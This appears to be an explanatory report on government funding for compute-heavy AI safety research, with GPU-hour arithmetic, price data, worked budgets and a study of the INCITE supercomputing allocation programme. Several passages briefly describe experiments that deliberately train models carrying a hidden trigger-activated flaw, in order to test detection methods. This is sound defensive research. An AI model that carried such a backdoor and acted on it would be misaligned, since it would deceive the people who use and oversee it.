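# Government funding for AI safety research that needs large-scale computing

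## What compute-intensive safety research is and why public money is sought for it

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Some of it needs very little computing. The rest depends on compute, the processing capacity used to train, run or study AI models. Most of this capacity comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many of a neural network's calculations at once. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so four GPUs running continuously for 18 days use 1,728 GPU-hours.

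Models use compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, a model processes large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. Inference means running the finished model to get answers from it. Researchers also do a good deal of fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that alters an existing model.

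A government can support such work with a grant, which is money a research group may spend on staff, equipment or rented machines within the funder's rules. It can also give an allocation, which is the right to use a machine for a set number of hours, usually without any money.

### How much computing different kinds of safety work need

Theoretical research needs the least computing. Proving what a method of supervising AI systems can guarantee takes people and time, and perhaps a small experiment to illustrate the result.

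Studying the inside of a model costs more. Outside researchers do this on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They run text through the model, record its internal activity and look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a behaviour. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single good GPU. One with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common in data centres. Anthropic researchers who searched one of the company's Claude models thought that finding all such patterns would take much more compute than training the model had.

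In another line of work, researchers train models with deliberate flaws. They might build a model that behaves well until a certain phrase appears, then check whether detection methods find the flaw or whether safety training removes it. Fine-tuning an existing model is often enough, but studying how a flaw arises during the original training requires training from scratch, which takes much more computing. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed sample training steps on typical university hardware and extrapolated to full runs. They estimated that on four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, a model with 1 billion parameters would take 18 days to train and one with 6.9 billion would take 170. A modest experiment at the larger size might compare a flawed model with a clean one, training each three times to rule out chance. Those six runs would occupy the four GPUs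 for nearly three years.

Testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, can require a lot of computing power for inference. A single run may need little, but agents behave differently from run to run and the failures that matter most may be rare. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, and must repeat them for every model and safeguard being compared.

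The most compute-intensive safety research applies safety training to large models, to learn whether a method that works on a small model still works on a big one. Nobody expects a university to do this on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Training one in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Public funding could realistically support research that needs more computing than a university server provides but less than a frontier model requires.

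How much computing a study uses depends more on its method than on its subject. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, compared GPU use across papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Papers on training from scratch reported significantly more GPUs than papers on fine-tuning or inference. The field of application made no significant difference.

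### The case for public money

Safety knowledge is hard to sell. If a company publishes a reliable test for deception in language models, competitors and regulators can use it for free. The company bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it will tend to spend less on such work than the work is worth to society. Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, uses this argument to justify its own grants. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* says that commercial incentives for foundational safety science are often weaker than those for better products, especially where the benefits are diffuse or distant.

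The argument does not include an estimate of the shortfall, and it is stronger for some research than for others. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, but much weaker reasons to study a problem that may only appear in systems two generations away, or to publish a method that would mainly help a rival.

Public funding also affects who can check the companies' claims. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) argues that influential models receive less scrutiny as academics lose the means to work on large models. It recommends publicly sponsored computing that prioritizes interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), safety and security. People who build tools for regulators and auditors also face a shortage of computing power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall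 and colleagues, 2025) lists providing compute among the unsolved problems of outside access, along with giving third parties access to the models.

Companies already give outside researchers access to computing through cloud credits, which are prepaid use of a provider's computers or models. The worry is that researchers who depend on a company for equipment will drift towards the questions and models that suit the company. There is little direct evidence of pressure, but *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) found a pattern consistent with drift in 104,226 scientific papers. Public funding was associated with more use of open-weight models, and industry cloud credits with less. These associations are across all of science, and researchers who already wanted a closed model may have applied for the credits that pay for it. The difference still matters for safety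 work, because researchers cannot examine the inside of a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

Public compute does not solve the access problem either, because a university with a thousand GPUs still cannot study a frontier model whose owner keeps it closed. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* describes one remedy, in which Anthropic gave Greenblatt an employee's level of access while he worked elsewhere. He thinks this can help researchers avoid conflicts of interest and undue influence. However, such researchers still have confidentiality obligations, and the company decides whom to admit.

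Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner of a chip can exclude people from it and measure what they use, which is far harder with data or algorithms. This gives governments a practical reason to work through computing, since a funder that controls machine time can direct it to the research it wants.

### Evidence of a gap

The figures that recur in this debate come from a small survey. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues asked academic AI researchers what computing resources they could use for a single project, recruiting respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60 per cent of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Some 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 per cent rated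 their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Forty-one per cent had a cluster that could not run one job across several servers, which puts larger models out of reach however many GPUs the university owns.

Fifty volunteers are a weak basis for a national budget, and people short of GPUs had more reason to answer. Hao and colleagues' newer, larger study found the same number, a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. They also surveyed 229 first authors. Where they could compare an author's answer with the paper, 46 per cent of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, so published figures probably understate consumption. Those figures also reflect what people managed with the machines they had, so they are little evidence of what people would have done with more.

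The number of GPUs universities provide varies by country. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users across Australian institutions, or roughly one for every three users.

The contrast with industry is easier to document. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models. Of those in the top quarter for compute in their period, academic laboratories produced around 65 per cent in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. The largest self-supervised model (the family that includes language models) from an academically led team used less than 1 per cent of the compute used for industry's largest, even with help from a national laboratory's supercomputers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that by 2024 industry was producing nearly 90 per cent of notable models,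 and that the research organisation Epoch AI could identify none from academia.

Public programmes narrow the gap for some researchers. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. They also report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities took roughly three quarters of the time on national shared machines between 2014 and 2023.

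Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top AI developers together probably used less than half. A government with money could therefore find machines to buy or rent. Besiroglu and colleagues name funding as one key reason for the shortage of compute in academia. Another is that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom university groups seldom employ, and buying hardware does not fix this.

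### Whether compute is the main constraint

Researchers who lack GPUs may be limited more by something else. In 2023 Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported on a survey of more than four hundred American AI researchers and concluded that compute was not their primary constraint. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues published fuller results from the same survey in *Resource Democratization* (2024), so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

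In a survey of AI researchers, 90 per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 per cent gave large amounts of compute that rating. If their budget doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had abandoned or rejected projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most demanding projects. More respondents said government could usefully provide grant funding (325) than compute (268).

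The survey is limited as evidence against a public compute programme for safety. It was conducted in mid-2022, before ChatGPT and most current safety methods for language models existed. About 530 of some 31,000 people contacted replied, fewer than 2 per cent, and they worked across all of AI, including robotics and computer vision. GPU-hours on old and new cards were also counted equally, which may hide part of the difference between universities and companies. Even among these respondents, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute.

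The most useful result is that people who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough, and academics among the heaviest users worried most of all. Researchers who do compute-intensive safety work are heavy users by definition. The survey is therefore good evidence against spreading GPU-hours thinly over every AI researcher in the country, but rather weak evidence against concentrating them on projects that cannot run otherwise. Gelles and colleagues caution that heavy users are also the quickest to take up new machines, so an open offer of compute could widen the divide between them and everyone else.

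Newer studies measure results instead of opinions. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers on language processing and recorded the hardware each one reported. Among papers with usable figures, the top fifth by hardware accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the total GPU capability each year but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. Ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank within its topic and year. Hao and colleagues also found that papers using more compute tended to have more citations, so the two studies differ mostly in emphasis. Neither includes experiments that nobody ran. Citations are also a poor measure of safety value, because a careful demonstration that a popular safeguard fails is useful even if few people cite it.

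*Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026), which summarises answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk, reports broad agreement at the event that talent is the binding constraint. Commenters objected that the organisers had drawn attendees largely from one intellectual circle, but the claim about talent is still plausible and is consistent with the CSET results. It implies that a public body should pay for engineers and researchers as well as machines, because a group without these staff will waste the machines.

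### Objections to public funding

AI companies create the risks and own the computers, so it seems natural that they should pay for the research. There are precedents for asking them to. Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

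In Gan's model, a company can take extra compute for safety research from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows that progress and delays any resulting benefits to customers. Under the model's baseline assumptions, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value once that research uses more than about 64 per cent of the company's compute. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The threshold depends on an invented scenario, but the accounts suggest that the company could supply the extra compute.

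Some people go further and doubt that anyone besides companies needs to fund experiments. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off from being considered effective altruism* would give experiments very little additional philanthropic money, because companies already run many and because, in the commenter's view, experiments on today's models cannot address the central difficulty. The second reason, if true, is an equally strong argument against company spending on these experiments.

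The demand that companies pay is a good objection about who should bear the cost, but a much weaker reason to leave the research to them. A company that funds its own safety research also chooses the questions and decides what to publish, so its funding does not provide an outside check. Pledges are also hard to verify. Gan notes that a cloud provider can tell training from inference, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Companies could also pay without choosing the projects. The economist Charles Jones, whom Gan cites, has raised the question of a tax on GPUs to fund safety research, which would put the cost on industry and could let a public body choose the projects.

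A different objection is that subsidised computing may speed up the progress that worries safety researchers. A group may use hours it won for safety work to build a stronger model. Or successful safety work may have other uses, as when a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Gan finds that committing a fixed share of compute to safety in advance has little downside in the model, unless safety work also advances capability. A public body can attach conditions to the hours it gives out, but it has much less control over what others do with a published result.

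## Estimating what a project needs

Applicants have to estimate how many hours of computing their research plan needs and what those hours will cost, and an official has to judge whether both estimates are plausible. The arithmetic takes only a few lines and is rough, but it is accurate enough to distinguish a 5,000-hour project from a 50,000-hour one, and it shows which assumptions affect the cost most.

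### From a research plan to GPU-hours

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computing that training takes depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processes. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the usual rule is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

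Dividing by the speed the processor really reaches gives the hours:

GPU-hours ≈ training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data or for each other. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia data-centre GPU that is still the market's reference, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only to networks with many of their parameters set to zero. An applicant who uses that figure will request half the hours the project needs. A well-tuned training run reaches about 40 per cent utilisation, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on an H100.

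For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 7 billion × 300 billion, or 1.26 × 10²² FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, training would take 31.5 million seconds on one GPU, or 8,750 GPU-hours.

The factor of six needs adjusting in some cases. If researchers freeze the original parameters and train only a small add-on, the factor is nearer four. Many recent open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so only that fraction counts towards the FLOP, though all the parameters still take up memory. In reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and learns from scores on them, the applicant also has to add the FLOP used to produce the answers.

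Memory also affects how many GPUs a project needs. Fine-tuning every parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens takes only about 15 GPU-hours of arithmetic, but it requires roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes in all. The job therefore needs at least fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs at once, however short it is.

For inference on a model that a company hosts, the estimate is a matter of price:

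inference cost = runs × tokens per run × price per token

If the researchers run the model on their own GPUs, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The estimate should assume much lower utilisation than in training, because a GPU generating text one token at a time spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory. Ten per cent is a cautious starting figure. The total budget is the computing cost, including an allowance for failed and repeated runs, plus storage and staff.

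### What an hour costs

An H100-hour has no single price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds and $3.53 for the median advertised rate, both for mid-October 2026. The two figures come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much a buyer can bargain.

Individual providers can charge well above either figure. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, including $5.97 for Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time. An official who sees $6 an hour in an application should ask why the rate is so high,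 but a provider may really have quoted it.

Newer chips cost more per hour but may be cheaper per calculation. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, 1.9 times its H100 rate, and the B200's peak speed is a little over twice the H100's. The saving disappears if the researchers' code uses the newer chip less efficiently.

Longer commitments usually cost less per hour, but their prices can still rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 per hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. It also reported that on-demand capacity was sold out. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a modest cluster, half the providers it asked had none left. A project that budgets the right price may therefore still not get the machines by its planned date.

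The cost of buying GPUs is harder to estimate than the cost of renting them. A single H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a blog post from Spheron, which rents out GPUs. At $3.50 an hour, $30,000 would rent an H100 for nearly a year of continuous use. A buyer must also pay for the server, networking, electricity and someone to run the machine.

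In early 2026, SemiAnalysis was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for hosted models. It was using billions of tokens a week, many of them for agents. That price is probably high now. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged during 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while GPU rents rose.

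Applicants and officials can at least start from the same GPU prices. S&P Global Energy has launched daily reference prices for four Nvidia GPUs in the United States, including the H100, per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output.

### Three worked budgets

The budgets below use rates of $3.50 per H100-hour, $5 per million tokens, $20 per terabyte per month for storage, and $150,000 a year for each member of staff, including overheads. The storage and staff figures are round numbers for illustration, and a doctoral student would cost much less.

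**An interpretability study.** A small group studies how an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters represents deception. It runs a billion tokens of text through the model and records the internal activity at four layers, which takes 390 GPU-hours at 10 per cent utilisation. It then trains 40 sparse autoencoders, small networks of about 2 billion parameters each that separate the recorded activity into distinct features. Each takes about 36 GPU-hours to train, or about 1,430 in total.

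The formula omits the larger use of GPU time, which is interactive work. Researchers keep the model loaded on four GPUs while they switch features on and off and watch what it does. At 40 hours a week for 30 weeks, this takes 4,800 GPU-hours, although the chips are idle most of the time. The total is about 6,600 GPU-hours, and a 50 per cent allowance for exploratory work that leads nowhere raises it to about 10,000.

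The estimate should also include storage. A typical model of this size produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so recording one layer for a billion tokens takes 16 terabytes. Four layers take 65 terabytes. All 80 would take 1.3 petabytes, so the group would do better to rerun the model when it needs another layer.

In an example **agent evaluation**, a team tests four hosted models under three safeguards, looking for a failure that may occur once in a thousand runs. Running each of the 12 combinations 3,000 times takes 36,000 runs. An agent processes its growing record of the task again at every step, so a run of 40 steps averaging 12,500 tokens each uses 500,000 tokens and costs $2.50. All 36,000 runs cost $90,000.

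Each agent also needs a small virtual computer, which costs about 13 cents an hour at Nebius's October rates for ordinary processors and memory, or $4,750 in total if each run lasts an hour. Having another model read every transcript once and mark the failures adds $4,500. Adding a quarter for reruns brings the total computing cost to $124,000. If the team tested only open-weight models of 70 billion parameters on rented GPUs, the 18 billion tokens in the main runs would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, or $24,500. That estimate depends on GPU utilisation, which is a guess until someone measures it.

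The choice of research question can change this budget more than any difference in prices. Three thousand runs will probably catch a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, but they are far too few to show that a safeguard halves the failure rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the team needs about 47,000 runs with the safeguard and 47,000 without, which would cost $235,000 in tokens for a single comparison. An official should ask whether the applicant means to find failures or to measure how well a safeguard reduces them.

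A training experiment might study how a hidden flaw develops while a model trains. Researchers would train a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens six times, three with the flaw and three without. Each run would take 8,750 GPU-hours, or 52,500 for all six. Ten trial runs on a 1-billion-parameter model, to find workable settings, would add only 830 GPU-hours in total. A 30 per cent allowance brings the estimate to about 69,000 GPU-hours.

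Each full run takes less than six days on 64 GPUs, compared with three months on four. The researchers also save 50 copies of each model during training to see when the flaw appears, and these copies fill about 30 terabytes.

| | Interpretability study | Agent evaluation | Training experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main computing need | 10,000 GPU-hours | 36,000 agent runs, plus reruns | 69,000 GPU-hours |
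| Computing | $35,000 | $124,000 | $243,000 |
| Storage | $10,500 for eight months | negligible | $7,200 for a year |
| Staff | $150,000 (one person-year) | $150,000 (one person-year) | $450,000 (three person-years) |
| Total | about $196,000 | $274,000 | about $700,000 |

Staff cost more than computing in all three. An award of machine time alone would cover about a third of the cost of the training experiment and less than a fifth of the cost of the interpretability study.

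### What awards of different sizes can do

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to estimate how much research an award allows. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers. The smallest award in the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, is up to 10,000 GPU-hours. The largest in its 2026 *AI open access call*, which was for AI in science, was 1.4 million GPU-hours. Each chip in the main machine, Isambard-AI, contains a GPU of the H100's generation, so it is fair to assume 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU for well-tuned code.

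At that speed, 10,000 GPU-hours give about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. This is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model only once, on about 340 billion tokens. The same hours would in principle cover nearly 700 runs of the short fine-tuning job described earlier.

The largest award provides about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 4.8 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the rule's estimate for training the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of 2023. Spread over 12 months, the award is equivalent to 160 GPUs running day and night.

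The largest award still provides much less compute than frontier training uses. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times that award. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 250 times the award. Even if the UK gave one project all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips, at 40 per cent utilisation the project would need nearly four months to match GPT-4's training compute and more than seven years to match Grok 4's.

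Awards on this scale can pay for studies of existing models and for training small and medium-sized models, but not for training a frontier one. When a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, training models of several sizes is often more useful than a single large run.

The computing needed for such a series rises steeply with model size. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute is to use 20 tokens of text per parameter, so doubling the parameters also doubles the text and quadruples the computing. Training models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters this way takes about 28,000 GPU-hours, three quarters of them for the largest model. Adding a 32-billion-parameter model would take another 85,000. An official trimming such a request should usually remove the largest model before cutting repeats at smaller sizes, unless the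 purpose is to test the method at that scale.

### A real budget: the Berkeley grant

Published budgets for safety computing are rare, but one is available from private philanthropy. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records an award of $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory to buy compute. The award was made in May 2025 on the recommendation of the funder Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt, his graduate students and others affiliated with the university were to use the compute for AI safety research.

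At $3.50 an hour, the money would pay for 739,000 GPU-hours, or 28 H100s running continuously for three years. Hao and colleagues found that the median published paper used four GPUs, and at that size seven projects could run at a time. The money would also pay for about ten of the training experiments described above. The total compute would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4.

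The largest UK award therefore provides nearly twice as much machine time as the whole Berkeley grant, but the holder must use it within a year. Renting 1.4 million GPU-hours at $3.50 each would cost $4.9 million. A laboratory that runs experiments steadily might still prefer the smaller amount spread over three years, because it rarely knows in the first year what it will need in the third.

How much computing the Berkeley grant buys depends a good deal on when and how the laboratory spends it. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 index at $3.34 an hour in the quarter of the award, when one-year contracts cost $1.80 to $2.10. The full grant would have bought about 775,000 hours at the index price and 1.3 million at the middle of the contract range. A third of the grant, spent on one-year contracts, would have bought 507,000 hours at the October 2025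 price and 367,000 five months later.

### How estimates go wrong

Utilisation is the easiest assumption to get wrong. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from 2024, provide a check. At 40 per cent utilisation, the rule gives about 26 million GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, and Meta reported 30.8 million. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it gives 500,000, and Meta reported 1.46 million. The reported hours may include work besides the main run, but a nearly threefold gap at a company with expert engineers suggests that a university group should not assume 40 per cent until it has measured its own utilisation.

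Prices can move in either direction. The SemiAnalysis index fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, so a budget from 2023 would have been far too high. Anyone who expected the fall to continue would have budgeted too little for 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100 price on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in one month that summer. By late November the market for newer chips had turned again. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, drawing on reporting by The Information, cites an executive at one AI company who said multi-year rents for some advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. A budget should therefore use the price on the day of application and show what happens if it is a quarter higher.

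Cheaper tokens do not guarantee a smaller bill either. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes companies whose computing costs rose while token prices fell, because they used more tokens and left agents running all the time. Research teams can easily do the same. If agents become able to work for 200 steps instead of 40, testing them uses at least five times as many tokens, and more if each step rereads the growing record of earlier steps.

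The models also change during a project. A company may release a new version halfway through an evaluation, and reviewers will want to see it in the results. In the agent evaluation above, each additional model costs $22,500 in tokens before any reruns. A company may also withdraw an old version, after which nobody can repeat the original tests. Researchers can keep copies of open-weight models, but they may still need to repeat their work on a newer one for the findings to stay relevant. Budgeting for one extra model from the start is sensible.

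A pilot can answer several of these questions with little computing time. AIRR's smallest award, which lasts three months, is partly for measuring how code performs before a larger application. For the training experiment, two hours on 64 GPUs would use 128 GPU-hours and show how many tokens each GPU processes per second. The estimate was based on about 9,500. If the measured rate is 6,000, utilisation is about 25 per cent and the six main runs need 83,000 GPU-hours instead of 52,500. The group can then improve its code, ask for more time or drop a run before committing to the full experiment.

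A pilot for an agent evaluation should measure tokens per run across a few hundred runs, including the longest, because a few agents stuck in loops can use a large share of the budget. It should also count the runs that crash for reasons unrelated to the model.

Researchers cannot use a pilot to predict next year's GPU prices or whether an idea will fail after three months, so the budget needs a contingency for both. If a project that rents its machines adds 30 per cent for reruns and then 25 per cent for price rises, its computing budget grows by 63 per cent, because the two multiply. Giving every project its full contingency at the outset would tie up money that many never need, so a funder can hold some of it in a reserve shared across the programme. A shared reserve works well for failed runs, which seldom affect every project in the same month, but it protects much less against a rise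 in GPU prices, which affects every project that rents.

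## How simulation science programmes pay for large computing

Scientists who simulate stars, reactors or proteins have for decades needed more computing than a university can own. Governments usually support them in three separate ways. A ministry or agency buys the computer and pays for its electricity and operators. An allocation programme gives research groups hours on it. Research grants pay the people who write the code and interpret the results, and these grants often come from a different office with its own deadline and reviewers.

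Splitting the payments makes sense because a leading supercomputer can cost half a billion dollars, far more than any single grant, and serves hundreds of groups before it becomes obsolete. Holding one competition for its computing time also lets reviewers compare all the requests. But a project needs all three payments at the same time, and often nobody is responsible for making sure it gets them.

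### INCITE, from call to renewal

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the clearest example of a programme that awards computing time but no money. The time is on two of the US Department of Energy's (DOE) largest machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Both are exascale computers, which can perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, regardless of who funds them. They pay nothing if they publish their results, but companies that keep their results private pay the full cost.

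INCITE issues one call a year. The call for 2027 opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June, with decisions scheduled for November and machine time from 1 February 2027. Applicants therefore commit to a plan more than seven months before they can start. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* allow 15 pages for the main case, typically four on why the research matters, six on objectives and milestones and five on the computing. Applicants must also fill in a table with the hours, storage and completion date of each milestone, and INCITE will not review a proposal without it.

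INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine, where a node-hour is one server used for one hour. A Frontier node has four GPUs, so 500,000 node-hours on Frontier is 2 million GPU-hours, more than the largest award in the UK's 2026 call for AI in science.

Applicants must also show that they need a machine of this size. INCITE usually expects production runs to use at least 20 per cent of the machine, or nearly 2,000 nodes at once on Frontier. A project made up of many small runs can qualify if a smaller machine would take impractically long to finish them and the team has software to manage the volume. Applicants cannot bundle small jobs merely to reach the threshold.

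Panels of scientists, each covering one discipline, review the proposals. According to INCITE (2024), one primary and two secondary reviewers read each proposal, and the panel meets to rate and rank all its proposals. Reviewers are anonymous and take no part in cases where they have a conflict of interest. A separate data and AI panel may also assess a proposal. Potential scientific impact carries the most weight.

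In a readiness review, computing experts, many of them facility staff, check whether the project's code can use the machine well. At least one expert from each facility looks at every submission. The reviewers look mainly at how the run time changes as the team adds nodes. If doubling the nodes shortens a run by only a quarter, the larger run uses 50 per cent more node-hours to get the same answer, and the team would do better to run at the smaller size or fix the code first. A good readiness score cannot win an award on its own, but a promising team with unready code may get a small preliminary allocation to work on it.

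The awards committee consists of the facilities' directors, their directors of science, other senior managers and the INCITE programme manager. It combines the panels' rankings with the readiness reports. When requests exceed the available time, it works out how far it can cut each project's hours while leaving enough for a significant result. A clear milestone table helps the committee see which results a smaller award would still allow. DOE must approve the projects. Applicants may appeal against procedural errors but not against the panel's scientific judgement.

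The committee gives out all of INCITE's hours at once, leaving no reserve for teams that run out. Those teams can keep submitting jobs at lower priority or ask whether another programme has spare time. The facilities may also take hours back from a team that has barely used them, after talking to its lead researcher. Each project reports every quarter. Besides machine time, an award includes part of the time of a consultant on the facility's staff, who usually has a doctorate and looks after four or five projects.

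Awards last one to three years, but a three-year award must be renewed each year. The team reports on its milestones, and reviewers check its progress and whether the project has changed. INCITE has refused some renewals for lack of progress, or because a change of scope meant the project no longer met its criteria. When the award ends, the team has to compete again as a new applicant. Gaute Hagen, a nuclear physicist at Oak Ridge, received 693,000 node-hours for 2021 on Summit, Frontier's predecessor, according to insideHPC's *INCITE Awards HPC Time to 51 Research Projects on ORNL, Argonne Supercomputers* (2020). He won a new award for 2026, with 1 million node-hours on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora. Good groups can evidently keep their access for years, but they cannot promise their staff that it will continue.

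### What happened in the 2026 round

For 2026, INCITE (2025) announced 75 projects chosen from 143 proposals for a total of more than 141 million node-hours. The awards took up 60 per cent of the available time on the machines, which that year still included Polaris, a smaller system at Argonne. The breakdown in the table comes from *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026), which counts 142 proposals, 122 of them new and 20 renewals.

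| | Frontier | Aurora | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-hours requested | 82 million | 53 million | 6.9 million |
| Node-hours awarded | 37 million | 29.3 million | 2.45 million |
| Projects with time on the machine | 50 | 37 | 15 |
| Median award in node-hours | 700,000 | 780,000 | 150,000 |

The median Frontier award equals about three days' use of the whole machine. The total of 141 million node-hours is only a rough measure of demand because nodes differ between machines. An Aurora node has six GPUs and a Frontier node has four.

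Nineteen of the 20 renewals succeeded, compared with 46 per cent of the new proposals. Reviewers rated about 125 proposals (88 per cent) as meritorious, so around 50 of those received no hours. The committee accepted 53 per cent of the proposals and awarded 48 per cent of the hours requested. Unless the successful teams had asked for much more than the others, the committee dealt with the shortage mainly by rejecting projects rather than cutting their hours. That is sensible for simulation, because a project given half its hours may produce a result too coarse to be useful.

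Demand for INCITE computing time used to exceed supply by a wider margin. Applicants requested nearly four times the time available for 2021, but by 2026 requests were about twice the supply. INCITE supported 51 projects for 2021. It supported a record 75 for 2024, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* (2023), and 81 for 2025, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*. New machines probably explain most of the improvement, since Frontier arrived in 2022 and Aurora followed, and stricter reviewing alone would not have made room for more projects.

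INCITE also sets aside 10 per cent of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have never led an INCITE project. The same reviewers judge their proposals by the same criteria, and the committee considers them separately only when it makes its decisions. In the 2026 round, 37 applied and 13 succeeded, according to Berrill and colleagues, or 14 according to the November announcement. Their success rate of 35 per cent was lower than for new proposals as a whole, but they received 16 per cent of the time. Since that is more than the share reserved for them, they don't seem to have needed the set-aside, at least in that year. It would matter more if established groups filled the top of every ranking.

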